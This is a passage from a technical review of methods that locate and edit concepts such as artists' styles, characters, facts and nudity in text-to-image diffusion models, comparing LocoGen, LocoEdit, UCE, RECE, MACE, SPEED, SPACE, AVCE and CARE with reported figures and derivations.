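In the first four models, each kind of concept had its own location, whichever prompt Basu and colleagues used. They take the match between OpenJourney and v1.5 as a sign that the location depends more on the architecture than on the training data. But fine-tuning may have left the existing locations in place. Version 2.1 is a better test because it has a similar U-Net but a different text encoder. Its locations for objects and facts were different, so the architecture alone doesn't determine where the controlling layers are.

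In DeepFloyd IF, the location varied with the prompt. It was layer 12 for three different Van Gogh prompts and layer 16 for Monet prompts. This suggests that the location depends on the artist or fact rather than the exact wording, but the published examples are too few to be sure. Editing DeepFloyd IF would require a new search for each concept. LocoEdit also had trouble at the locations it was given in this model, even though swapping the prompt there worked.

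The reported numbers are hard to reuse, partly because the 2024 paper by Basu and colleagues gives conflicting values for the window size $m$. For SD-XL, the values differ among the main text, a figure caption and the appendix. The window for facts in SD-XL is three layers in the text and five in the caption, and the window for style in v2.1 is two layers in the text and three in the caption.

The numbering is also ambiguous. For SD-XL, the appendix gives each cross-attention layer one number, from 0 to 69. Under this numbering, layer 15 is in the U-Net's downsampling path and layer 45 is in its upsampling path, both at the lowest resolution. For the other models, the appendix numbers key and value matrices separately, so Stable Diffusion v1.5 has entries from 0 to 31 for its 16 layers.

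The meaning of "layer 8 with $m=2$" depends on which numbering is used. In the appendix's numbering, entries 8 and 9 are the key and value matrices of a single layer in the downsampling path. If the numbers refer to whole layers, as in the description of LocoGen, they mean two layers in the upsampling path, with four matrices in total. The appendix captions mention one unique layer for style, which fits the first reading. The result for facts in v2.1 fits the second better, because a window starting at entry 7 would begin with a value matrix and leave out the key matrix of the same layer. Given this ambiguity, it is safer to rerun the search than to copy the numbers.

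### The human study

CLIP can miss visible changes, so Basu and colleagues also asked five people to rate 132 pairs of images, 33 from each of four models. Each pair contained a normal image and one generated with the other prompt given to the controlling layers. The raters judged whether the style, object or fact had changed.

The paper reports a "verification rate" of 92.58%, or 611 of 660 judgements. This rate measures how often the raters confirmed a change, not how complete the change was.

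The study also had no comparison pairs in which other layers received the swapped prompt, so it can't show how much better the controlling layers are than a randomly chosen window. The raters saw images from the prompt swap, so their judgements do not apply to models whose weights LocoEdit has changed.

### Do other studies find the same pattern?

Independent work on SD-XL supports the idea that a few layers can control one part of an image. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, looked for the layers that control written words, such as the text on a sign. They used the same kind of prompt swap, but tested one cross-attention layer at a time. They also used a text-recognition program instead of CLIP to compare the words in the image with the prompt.

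Three of SD-XL's 70 layers stood out, numbers 55 to 57, which hold 0.61% of the model's parameters. In DeepFloyd IF, only layer 17 of 22 did. When the swapped prompt had both a different scene and a different word, the image kept its original scene but took on the new word, so these layers seem fairly specialised. In SD-XL, the match with the original word fell from 0.35 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the match with the new word rose from 0.21 to 0.33. Even the highest of these scores is low because SD-XL often misspells words without a swap.

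Staniszewski and colleagues also varied the number of layers in which they swapped the prompt. Too few left the old word in place, while too many damaged the rest of the image. One picture lost its fish, and in another, Japanese writing appeared on a robot's chest. This damage is a good reason for LocoGen to search for the smallest window of layers that works.

*Abstract-LoRA* (2026) ran a coarser version of the test, swapping the prompt in a whole block of SD-XL's layers. For a picture of a woman taking a selfie, swapping it in one block changed the woman but not the background, while another did the reverse. The paper also cites earlier work, B-LoRA, that linked one block to content and another to style. These results don't confirm LocoGen's exact layer numbers, but they make it more likely that different layers of SD-XL control different aspects of an image.

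### Why only adjacent layers?

LocoGen tests only sets of adjacent layers, which keeps the search practical. There are 54,740 ways to choose three of SD-XL's 70 cross-attention layers, but only 68 ways to choose three in a row. With five layers, the numbers are about 12.1 million and 66.

The search finds the shortest run of adjacent layers that is sufficient to control a style, which may include layers that aren't needed. For example, if layers 3 and 9 together control a style, the window must cover all seven layers from 3 to 9, even though the five in between have no effect on the style. Editing those five could cause unintended changes without helping to remove the style.

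Testing single layers, as Staniszewski and colleagues did, can find important layers that are far apart, but it can miss layers that have an effect only in combination. The three layers they found in SD-XL are neighbours, which is some evidence that searching only neighbouring layers is reasonable, at least for written words. A compromise would be to start with the best single layer and repeatedly add whichever other layer helps most. For three layers in SD-XL, that would take 207 tests, about three times as many as testing every run of three neighbouring layers.

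### When the prompt leaves something open

Prompt swaps can only test information stated in a prompt. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) point out that many details of an image come from choices the prompt leaves open. For example, "A photo of a person" doesn't specify a gender, and "USA President" doesn't name anyone.

To study such choices in Stable Diffusion v1.5, they generated images from open prompts and labeled them with a classifier. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activity to predict the label. Probes predicted the labels better from self-attention layers than from cross-attention layers, especially near the middle of the U-Net.

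A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but the choice may happen elsewhere. Zaleska and colleagues so also pushed the activity of two to four of these layers in the direction the probes had learned. Their measure of gender imbalance, which is zero when the outcomes match the intended balance, fell from 0.564 to 0.087, with little loss of image quality. These layers can clearly influence the choice, but the experiment doesn't prove that the choice normally happens there.

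In its tests on facts, LocoGen replaces "President of the United States" with "Joe Biden" in a few layers. This shows where an explicit name can change the person in the picture, but not where the model chose a president when the prompt gave no name. LocoEdit can still use the result because it redirects the phrase to a name. For an unstated gender or age, self-attention layers may be a better target, but their inputs depend on the partly generated image, so an editor can't compute the edit from the prompt alone.

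## What did the edits change in Stable Diffusion and SD-XL?

Basu and colleagues ran LocoEdit at the locations they had found with LocoGen in Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.1, OpenJourney and SD-XL. They tried three kinds of edit and scored the images with CLIP.

| Kind of concept | Old phrase and replacement | Result in the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Van Gogh or Monet → a painting | Largest fall in CLIP-Score in v1.5 and OpenJourney, smaller in v2.1 and SD-XL |
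| Object | Snoopy → dog, Nemo → fish, R2-D2 → robot | CLIP-Score fell in all four, but often only distinctive traits changed |
| Fact | US president → Joe Biden, British monarch → Prince Charles | CLIP-Score for the new answer rose about equally in all four |

In the example images, the Van Gogh edit removes the artist's brushstrokes and sometimes the patterns in the sky. The four models may have done equally well on facts because a fact edit only redirects a phrase to a person the model can already generate. The choice of "Prince Charles" fits this explanation because, although Charles became king in 2022, the older title probably matches more of the training captions. The other replacement, Joe Biden, has since gone out of date, as Donald Trump succeeded him in January 2025.

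On v1.5, Basu and colleagues also compared LocoEdit with earlier methods, including their own DiffQuickFix, which edits the text encoder. LocoEdit was about as good at removing styles, better at updating facts and slightly worse at removing objects. They attribute the last result to LocoEdit changing certain features of a character, which they say is enough to remove the trademarked features. CLIP-Score can't confirm this, because a small drop could mean either that the dog no longer resembles Snoopy or that Snoopy's ears changed slightly.

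### How much can the chosen layers change?

The human study of LocoGen helps explain why some edits were incomplete. Its raters scored prompt swaps from 1 (no change) to 5 (complete change), so the scores indicate how much an image can change when the chosen layers receive an entirely different prompt. The 92.58% verification rate counts every rating above 1.

| Share of ratings | 2 or higher | 4 or higher | 5 |
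|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | 90% | 38% | 14% |
| Objects | 92% | 62% | 39% |
| Facts | 100% | 87% | 59% |

Only one in seven style ratings was a 5. If a full prompt swap in these layers leaves part of the style in place, an edit that imitates the swap probably will too, because the other layers still receive "Van Gogh" in the prompt.

The share of 4s and 5s also differed by model, at 62% for OpenJourney, 58% for v1.5, 50% for SD-XL and 43% for v2.1. These figures combine styles, objects and facts, but OpenJourney and v1.5 also had the highest CLIP-Scores for style edits. Some of the weakness in v2.1 and SD-XL may therefore come from the choice of layers rather than from the formula.

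### The test on ordinary prompts

To check for unintended changes, Basu and colleagues paired each of 80 everyday objects with a beach, a forest, a city and a house to make 320 prompts. They compared the average CLIP-Score on these prompts before and after editing.

| | After a style edit | After an object edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 30.04 | 30.04 |
| LocoEdit | 29.99 | 29.40 |
| DiffQuickFix | 29.61 | 29.32 |

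LocoEdit's style edit lowered the average by 0.05 points, compared with 0.43 for DiffQuickFix. The two methods removed styles about equally well, so this difference favours LocoEdit. For objects, LocoEdit lowered the average by 0.64 points and DiffQuickFix by 0.72. That gap is too small to mean much without a margin of error, and LocoEdit's object edits were also weaker.

An average over 320 prompts can hide serious damage to a single concept. Each object appears in four prompts. If an edit stopped the model from drawing one object, and each of that object's prompts lost 10 points, the average would fall by only 0.125. The fall of 0.64 after the object edit could therefore mean a slight loss everywhere or a 10-point loss on every prompt for about five objects.

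The prompts also contain no artists' names. They can test whether a model without Van Gogh's style still draws a bicycle on a beach, but not whether it still paints like Monet. A closed-form edit spreads to concepts whose text embeddings overlap with the edited concept's, so an editor should check other painters' styles first.

### Is it better to edit a few layers or all of them?

LocoGen's search is worthwhile only if editing the layers it finds works better than editing all of them. Basu and colleagues say that it does, though only for objects and facts, and their direct comparison is a set of example images. In some of these, editing every cross-attention layer produces the wrong object or person, while the local edit produces the right one. The examples show that such failures occur, but not how often.

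Another of their experiments gives indirect evidence that a small edit may be enough. For a Van Gogh prompt in v1.5, they started the swap at layer 8 and widened it from one layer to nine. The CLIP-Score fell little after two layers, so giving more layers the new prompt removed little more of the style. The experiment doesn't show that these two layers are the best ones to edit, or that leaving the others unedited protects other concepts.

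A proper test would apply the same formula, with the same prompts and $\lambda$, to the chosen layers, to every other window of that size, and to all layers at once. It would then measure how well each edit removed the target and how it affected related concepts. In v1.5 this would take only 16 fast edits per concept. The paper contains no such comparison.

### A warning from language models

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no connection between where a language model stores a fact and the best place to edit it. Researchers who edit language models had assumed these were the same place, so there is good reason to ask for this test.

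They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, could complete correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the model's layers, then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, which makes a rank-one change to a single feed-forward matrix. They repeated the edit at nine layers.

The strength of the tracing effect at a layer was a poor guide to how well edits worked there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so it worked almost regardless of where tracing had located the fact.

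Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. The link was strongest, though still weak, when the edit had to produce the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses.

Their tentative explanation is that a language model builds up information over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and finding the ones that happen to store it does not show which layer to edit.

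This result doesn't refute LocoGen, because LocoGen's prompt swap is much closer to the edit than causal tracing is, and because Hase and colleagues studied only short factual statements in two language models. But their criticism of earlier work applies to LocoGen too. A successful edit at the recommended place doesn't show that the place was necessary, or that another would have been worse.

### Do image models show the same gap?

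The evidence from image models is mixed. In the text encoder of early Stable Diffusion, DiffQuickFix worked well only in the layer that tracing had identified, so the editing results were consistent with the tracing results.

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) describes a method that updates only the first block of the text encoder but can take the target representation from any block. Targets from early blocks removed the concept more strongly but did much more harm to other concepts. Targets from the last blocks gave a better balance between removing the concept and preserving others, so the best source for the target was different from the block being edited. The experiment didn't vary which block was updated, so it doesn't show whether the first is the best one to edit.

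Kumar and colleagues provide the closest numerical comparison of local and all-layer editing, though not in U-Net models. They compared LocoEdit with UCE, which they applied to all cross-attention layers, in SD3.5, FLUX and two sizes of Infinity, which generates an image piece by piece instead of removing noise. The table gives their results for removing objects, with LocoEdit first and UCE second in each cell.

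| Model | Unlearning accuracy | Retain accuracy for other objects |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 | 38% / 84% | 86% / 82% |
| FLUX | 36% / 87% | 91% / 82% |
| Infinity-2B | 86% / 72% | 68% / 69% |
| Infinity-8B | 89% / 75% | 71% / 69% |

In SD3.5 and FLUX, the local edit usually failed to remove the object. A likely reason is how the layers were chosen. Instead of using LocoGen's search, Kumar and colleagues zeroed the keys and values of three neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far CLIP-Score fell on 100 everyday prompts. This finds layers that matter for prompts in general, which may not be the ones that control a particular object.

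Infinity gives every layer the same text embeddings, as LocoGen requires. In Infinity, the local edit removed more objects than UCE did and preserved about as many of the other objects. But it did worse after a style edit, when the classifier still recognised 62% to 63% of objects, compared with 69% to 74% after UCE. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers edited, because UCE's formula has terms to protect other concepts, which can weaken the removal.

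Changing fewer weights doesn't guarantee less damage. In their paper on double projections, Zhang and colleagues removed ten objects from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one at a time. ConceptPrune, which switches off selected neurons in feed-forward layers, lowered accuracy on the other nine objects by an average of 32.5 percentage points, while UCE lowered it by 6.7. The damage depends on how much the changed weights contribute to other concepts, which a count of layers or neurons doesn't measure.

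### Later results on SD-XL

The 2024 evidence for SD-XL is limited. Basu and colleagues tested a handful of concepts with one automatic score and did not measure how an edit affected a large set of related concepts. Testing so few concepts could miss damage, because the double-projection experiments show that side effects can depend heavily on the concept removed. When Zhang and colleagues used UCE to remove "cassette player" from Stable Diffusion v1.4, accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 20.8 points, but it didn't fall at all when they removed "English springer", a breed of dog.

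*Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) includes a larger test of artists' styles. It compares several closed-form methods on SD-XL, though not LocoEdit, and checks five other styles after removing Van Gogh's. Each cell below gives the CLIP-Score and then the CLIP accuracy, which is the share of images that CLIP still matches to the requested style. Accuracy moves in steps of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 images per style, so small differences mean little.

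| SD-XL after removing Van Gogh | Van Gogh | Monet | Picasso | Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.81 / 100% | 33.67 / 100% | 34.06 / 100% | 35.53 / 98% |
| UCE | 33.56 / 86% | 33.60 / 94% | 33.68 / 98% | 35.52 / 96% |
| SPEED | 33.49 / 92% | 33.41 / 94% | 33.67 / 100% | 35.13 / 96% |
| SPACE | 30.00 / 72% | 31.88 / 88% | 27.85 / 58% | 30.99 / 74% |

UCE and SPEED preserved the other artists' styles but barely removed Van Gogh's. SPACE, Novello and Tonello's own method, removed more of his style but damaged Picasso's even more. SPACE did better when they removed Van Gogh and Monet together. Accuracy fell to 68% for Van Gogh and 74% for Monet but stayed at 92% for Picasso. With RECE, which extends UCE by also editing against prompts that could bring the concept back, accuracy was 70% for Van Gogh, 86% for Monet and 76% for Picasso.

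SPACE extends UCE's objective with a penalty on the absolute size of every weight, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The new objective has no closed-form solution, so SPACE repeats a simple update up to 1,000 times, which takes less than two minutes. Afterward, 80% to 90% of the weights it edits are zero.

Novello and Tonello argue that older closed-form methods are weaker in SD-XL because it has about 340 million key and value weights, compared with 19 million in v1.5, and UCE spreads tiny changes across all of them. Size alone is a doubtful explanation. The formula solves for each column of a matrix separately, so adding columns doesn't move the old phrase's keys and values further from their targets. They also found that increasing UCE's erasure strength didn't help, which would make sense if the phrase's keys and values were already close to those targets.

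The style may instead remain in parts of the prompt that the edit doesn't cover, such as the end marker or SD-XL's pooled text vector. Setting most of the weights to zero changes the keys and values of every token, including the end marker. That could explain why SPACE removes more of Van Gogh's style but also harms Picasso's.

In their results for nudity, the loss of effectiveness from v1.5 to the larger SD-XL varied by method. On prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, UCE reduced the number of images with nudity by 41% in v1.5 and by 39% in SD-XL, from 61 images to 37. The reduction shrank more for RECE, from 74% to 62%, and for SPEED, from 28% to 16%. SPACE left 16 images with nudity in SD-XL.

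In Juggernaut-XL, a model derived from SD-XL, Novello and Tonello varied the strength of SPACE's extra penalty. The strongest setting reduced the number of images with nudity from 78 to 19, and the weakest reduced it to 48. But stronger removal also changed the images for prompts without nudity more. Their kernel inception distance, which like FID measures how much two sets of images differ, rose from 0.004 to 0.011.

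Later evidence on editing facts and characters in SD-XL is still mostly visual. *SPEED* (2025) illustrates closed-form edits that turn Superman into Batman and Wonder Woman into an ordinary woman. The pictures show that such edits can work, but not how often they do.

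## How can an edit spare the other concepts?

LocoEdit limits changes to other concepts only through the penalty $\lambda$ and the small number of layers it edits. Neither lets an editor specify that Monet's style should be kept when Van Gogh's is removed. UCE, which appeared the year before LocoEdit, lets the editor name concepts to protect, and most later closed-form methods build on UCE.

### UCE: a list of concepts to protect

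Let the matrix $P$ hold one protected embedding per row, with $X$, $X'$ and $\hat W$ as before. UCE minimises

$$\|XW-X'\hat W\|^2+\|PW-P\hat W\|^2+\lambda\|W-\hat W\|^2.$$

The first term redirects the old phrases, as in LocoEdit. The second penalises any change in the keys or values of the protected concepts. Gandikota and colleagues obtain the third by adding an artificial protected embedding along each coordinate axis, which guarantees a unique solution. If the list of protected concepts is empty, the formula reduces to TIME's.

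Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W=(X^\top X+P^\top P+\lambda I)^{-1}(X^\top X'+P^\top P+\lambda I)\hat W,$$

so the change in the weights is

$$W-\hat W=(X^\top X+P^\top P+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top(X'-X)\hat W.$$

LocoEdit's change has the same form but lacks the term $P^\top P$. That term penalizes changes only in the directions that the protected embeddings span, which pushes the edit toward other directions. Gandikota and colleagues apply the formula in all cross-attention layers, but it works in any one of them, so an editor could also add the protected list to LocoEdit.

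Adding a protected list to TIME further reduced gender bias in a test across 35 professions. The measure of imbalance is 0 when a profession's images show equal numbers of men and women, and 1 when they all show the same gender. It averaged 0.67 in the unedited model, 0.44 after TIME, 0.31 after TIME with a protected list, and 0.22 after UCE's full procedure. After each round of UCE's procedure, CLIP classifies a set of test images, and any profession within 5% of its target moves to the protected list, so that later edits disturb it less.

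Protection matters less when concepts have little in common. Gandikota and colleagues also removed ten kinds of object one at a time, including a parachute, a church and a French horn, with no protected list. A classifier recognised the other nine in 79.8% of images on average, compared with 78.2% before the edits. UCE did less well in the double-projection experiments by Zhang and colleagues, so an edit can still harm even dissimilar objects.

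### What protection costs

In the earlier two-dimensional example, redirecting the old phrase $(1,0)$ to the output $(0,1)$ also changed the output for the related concept $(0.8,0.6)$. Suppose the related concept must now keep its old output, $(1.6,0.6)$, exactly.

The first row of $W$ is the output for $(1,0)$, so it has to be $(0,1)$. The output for the related concept is 0.8 times the first row plus 0.6 times the second row, $r$. Therefore

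$$0.8\,(0,1)+0.6\,r=(1.6,0.6),\qquad r\approx(2.67,-0.33).$$

But $r$ is also the output for the embedding $(0,1)$, the replacement phrase, which the original matrix mapped to $(0,1)$.

| Embedding | Old output | Edit without protection | Edit that protects $(0.8,0.6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, the old phrase | $(2,0)$ | $(0.02,0.99)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| $(0.8,0.6)$, the related concept | $(1.6,0.6)$ | $(0.02,1.39)$ | $(1.6,0.6)$ |
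| $(0,1)$, the replacement | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(2.67,-0.33)$ |

The edit removes the old phrase and spares the related concept, but the output for "painting" is now badly wrong. UCE penalises changes to the related concept instead of forbidding them, yet with $\lambda=0.01$ its output for the replacement is nearly the same, $(2.53,-0.26)$.

Adding the replacement to the protected list doesn't solve the problem. In two dimensions, the outputs for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ determine the output for $(0.8,0.6)$, so the three requirements conflict. UCE produces a compromise that meets none of them. The old phrase moves only about two-thirds of the way to its target, the related concept still moves about half as far as it did without protection, and the replacement ends up at $(0.47,0.76)$.

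Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates or more, which leaves much more room. A matrix can meet every target exactly as long as no embedding on the two lists is a weighted sum of the others, but each additional embedding uses up another dimension. Protecting close relatives of the target can also shift unlisted concepts more, because it leaves only a small part of the target's embedding for the edit to use. The weights must then change a lot along that part, and any unlisted concept whose embedding shares it moves further. In the example, the replacement moved a third further than the old phrase did, in the opposite direction. Kumar and colleagues note that repeated closed-form edits also accumulate distortions when removal requests arrive over time.

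To find UCE's limits, Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and protected the rest. After 100 erasures, the CLIP-Score on everyday captions had fallen from 31.32 to 30.08, and FID had barely changed. After 500 erasures, the score was 21.06 and FID had risen from 14.5 to 72.4. This test doesn't separate the effect of more erasures from the effect of less protection, because every additional erasure also shortened the protected list.

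In another test, they always erased ten artists but varied the number they protected. When they protected at least 500, the styles of 100 other artists, neither erased nor protected, barely changed. Artists' names probably share many directions in the embedding space, so a long list of protected artists can also protect artists who aren't on it.

### RECE: removing what is left

UCE can redirect "nudity" to an empty prompt and still leave other embeddings that produce nude images. This is possible because a closed-form edit has the same effect as replacing each embedding $u$ with $uM$ just before the edited layers. If $M$ is invertible, some embedding $u$ makes $uM$ equal to the removed concept's embedding $x$, which brings the concept back in every edited layer.

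After the unprotected edit in the example, that embedding is $(101,-100)$, far longer than any of the others. After the edit that protects the related concept exactly, it is $(0.25,0.75)$, which has an ordinary length. Protection can therefore make a removed concept easier to reach, although the two-dimensional example exaggerates the effect.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, search for such an embedding and remove it too. Their method, RECE, starts with a UCE edit and then finds the $u$ that minimises

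$$\sum_{\ell}\|uW_\ell-x\hat W_\ell\|^2+\mu\|u\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ runs over all the edited key and value matrices. This objective is quadratic in $u$, so it also has a closed-form solution. RECE applies UCE's formula to the result and repeats the search. The penalty $\mu$ favours short embeddings, whose removal changes the weights less. Without it, the model drew unrelated concepts poorly.

For nudity, Gong and colleagues used three rounds because the embeddings from later rounds no longer produced nude images, and removing them would only have harmed the model. They used Stable Diffusion v1.4 to generate one image for each of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate content, and used a detector to count the exposed body parts.

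| | Body parts detected | FID relative to the unedited model | Editing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 646 | – | – |
| UCE | 186 | 1.82 | 1.2 s |
| RECE | 66 | 2.82 | 3.4 s |

RECE removed much more while changing everyday images only slightly more. It was less thorough with male nudity, where 10 of 56 detections remained, compared with 8 of 204 for female nudity. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the word "nudity", because the unedited model draws almost only women when prompted with it.

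Adversarial prompts still worked fairly often. Two attacks that use the model's weights to find them succeeded about 80% of the time against UCE and 65% against RECE. An attack that doesn't need the weights succeeded 33% of the time against UCE and 13% against RECE. RECE thus blocks some of the prompts that recover an erased concept, but a search over text embeddings can still find others.

### MACE: a hundred concepts at once

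Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, first remove the traces that a concept leaves in the other tokens of a prompt, and then the concept itself. MACE combines closed-form edits with a small amount of training:

1. A closed-form edit changes the other words in prompts that contain the concept. In a prompt about an airplane, for example, they receive the keys and values they would have if the prompt mentioned the sky instead. The keys and values of "airplane" don't change yet.
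2. For each concept, 50 gradient steps train a LoRA, a small add-on to the weight matrices. The training reduces the attention that the relevant parts of the image give to the concept's tokens. It concentrates on later denoising steps, because early steps form only a rough outline that many people or objects share.
3. A second closed-form edit merges the add-ons into one set of matrices. It reproduces each add-on's output for its own concept while keeping protected outputs close to the original ones.

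Lu and colleagues tested the parts separately by removing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and checking 100 others with a face-recognition program.

| | Removed celebrities still recognised | Other celebrities still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Closed-form step for the other words only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| With add-ons, merged by averaging | 0.1% | 32.2% |
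| With add-ons, merged in closed form | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Full MACE, with the focus on later steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Training did most of the removal here. The closed-form merge and the choice of denoising steps were what kept the other celebrities recognisable.

Lu and colleagues also removed 100 artists' styles. FID on everyday captions rose from 14.0 to 77.7 after UCE, but was 12.7 after MACE. Gandikota and colleagues had measured only 15.1 for UCE with the same number of artists. The most likely explanation is that Gandikota and colleagues protected 900 artists, whereas Lu and colleagues set aside only 100 to keep. If so, UCE's performance with many edits depends heavily on how many concepts the editor protects.

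### SPEED: using only the free directions

UCE balances removal against protection, so errors in the protected concepts can build up as the number of removals grows. *SPEED* describes a method that instead rules out changes to the protected outputs. It finds the directions at right angles to every protected embedding and confines the edit to them. If $\Pi$ is the matrix that projects onto these directions, the new weights have the form

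$$W=\hat W+\Pi D,\qquad P\Pi=0,$$

so $PW=P\hat W$ whatever $D$ is. The method then chooses $D$ to bring the old phrases as close as possible to their replacements, with a penalty on large changes.

The number of free directions is 768 minus the number of independent protected embeddings. A long, varied list of protected concepts can therefore leave none. Earlier work on language models handled this by also treating directions as free if the protected embeddings had only small components along them, but edits then start to change the protected concepts.

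SPEED shortens the list instead. It first computes an edit without protection and measures how far each listed concept would move, then keeps only those that would move more than average. To cover related concepts that aren't on the list, it adds copies of the remaining embeddings, slightly altered in directions that have little effect on the layer's output, so the copies keep roughly the same meaning.

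SPEED also keeps the outputs unchanged for two embeddings that don't depend on the user's request, because any error in these outputs would affect every image. One embedding is for the marker at the start of every prompt, and the other is for the empty prompt, which the sampler uses for guidance.

In the paper's test of removing Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion v1.4, confining the edit to free directions still changed images in four other artists' styles. The FID between images from before and after the edit averaged 50.4. It fell to 48.2 with the two constant embeddings fixed, then to 38.0 with a shorter list, and then to 29.4 with the altered copies added. The CLIP-Score for Van Gogh also fell, from 27.2 to 26.3, so a shorter list helped with removal as well.

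The difference between methods was much larger when the paper removed 100 celebrities at once.

| | Removed celebrities still recognised | Others still recognised | FID on everyday captions | Editing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90.2% | 89.7% | – | – |
| UCE | 0% | 20.9% | 185 | 2 s |
| RECE | 2.4% | 23.7% | 178 | 11 s |
| MACE | 4.8% | 80.2% | 50 | 29 min |
| SPEED | 5.9% | 85.5% | 45 | 5 s |

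UCE's perfect removal score is misleading because the edited model could no longer draw most of the celebrities it was supposed to keep. Without training, SPEED retained slightly more than MACE and took seconds instead of half an hour.

### Do the methods carry over to SD-XL?

Most of this evidence comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion. The papers on UCE, RECE and MACE contain no measurements on SD-XL, and *SPEED* includes only example pictures from that model. Novello and Tonello later ran tests on SD-XL, where UCE and SPEED left Van Gogh's style largely intact. Their own method, SPACE, removed more of Van Gogh's style but damaged Picasso's.

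SPACE, from May 2026, removes concepts more strongly because a penalty drives many of its edited weights to zero. Without that penalty, 1,000 rounds of the same procedure produced images much like UCE's. But the zeros can also damage protected concepts. Novello and Tonello found that most weights reached zero early on, and that if they stopped there, the model reproduced Monet and Dalí poorly even though both were on the protected list. The remaining rounds adjusted the nonzero weights to restore them. The zeros also reduce the file of edited weights from 630 to about 190 megabytes.

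SPACE was more selective when all the similar styles were on the removal list. After Novello and Tonello removed Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso together, CLIP recognised their styles in 54%, 54% and 30% of images respectively. It still recognised Hokusai's style in 100% of images, but the rate for Warhol's fell from 98% to 80%.

In *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (October 2026), Deng, Li and colleagues argue that editing only keys and values leaves too much of the concept in the model. Their test bypasses the prompt by giving the edited model a partly noised latent that already contains traces of the removed concept, then checking whether the model completes the picture. Models edited with earlier methods often completed it, because the rest of the U-Net could still draw the concept.

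Their method, AVCE, therefore edits self-attention too. It first searches for embeddings that still evoke the concept and uses them in a cross-attention edit with a UCE-style protected list. For self-attention, where the inputs depend on the image, it runs the model with and without the concept and finds the positions where the prompt makes the most difference. The average of the features there, weighted by that difference, gives a row vector $f$. For a single concept, the edit is

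$$W_{\text{new}}=(I+\kappa f^\top f)^{-1}W.$$

This divides the layer's response along $f$ by $1+\kappa\|f\|^2$ and leaves features at right angles to $f$ unchanged. The formula has no list of concepts to protect, so it also weakens any other concept whose features have a component along $f$. AVCE then fine-tunes both kinds of attention layer, partly to preserve images for neutral prompts, so it is not a purely closed-form method.

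Deng and colleagues tested it mainly on SD-XL, and also on v1.5 and FLUX. The table gives their SD-XL results for removing several objects at once.

| | Removed objects still recognised | CLIP-Score on everyday captions | FID on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SD-XL | 87.2% | 31.6 | 11.9 |
| UCE | 0% | 22.3 | 37.4 |
| RECE | 0% | 22.2 | 35.7 |
| MACE | 64.3% | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| AVCE | 8.2% | 30.6 | 14.9 |

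UCE and RECE collapsed in this test, but not when Deng and colleagues removed artists' styles. In that test, UCE lowered the CLIP-Score for the removed styles only from 31.5 to 29.9, while AVCE lowered it to 24.4. UCE can therefore be too weak or far too destructive on SD-XL, depending on the task and settings.

AVCE removes concepts much better than the other methods, but the evidence that it spares other concepts is weaker. The main comparisons measure collateral change with everyday captions, not with concepts closely related to the removed one. AVCE also did far better than the other methods in the test that bypasses the prompt, but it had an advantage there because its training uses a signal from that kind of test.

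### Changing the values instead of the weights

A matrix edit applies to every prompt, including unrelated ones. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, July 2026) avoids this limit with CARE, a method that changes the value vectors during image generation instead of the weights. CARE builds on AdaVD, which subtracts from each value vector its component along the target's value vector, $t$. A gate keeps the subtraction small unless the two vectors are similar.

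The trouble with subtracting along $t$ is that Snoopy's value vector also contains features common to cartoon characters. CARE chooses a different direction. With the value vectors of $M$ protected concepts in the rows of a matrix $B$, and all vectors written as columns, it uses

$$d=\left(\tfrac{1}{M}B^\top B+\gamma I\right)^{-1}t.$$

As in UCE, the inverse reduces the components of $t$ that protected concepts use heavily. With a large $\gamma$, $d$ points along $t$ and CARE behaves like AdaVD. With a small $\gamma$, CARE removes only what distinguishes the target from the protected concepts.

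A very small $\gamma$ is risky, as the earlier example shows. The old phrase's value is $(2,0)$ and the protected concept's is $(1.6,0.6)$. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, a full subtraction turns the old phrase's value into about $(1.75,0.66)$, which is 1.1 times the protected concept's value. If the old phrase were Van Gogh and the protected concept were Monet, a prompt for Van Gogh would produce something close to Monet.

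Upman and colleagues ran their main character tests in Stable Diffusion v1.4 with $\gamma=0.5$. When they removed Snoopy, CARE lowered his CLIP-Score from 28.5 to 19.4, compared with 20.3 for AdaVD. It also changed Mickey Mouse less, with an FID of 4.4 instead of 5.7. When they removed Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE still changed SpongeBob and the other test characters less than AdaVD did, but it lowered Mickey's CLIP-Score only to 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD. CARE offers little protection once the weights are public, because a user can run the model without it.

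## Do these edits still work in models built differently?

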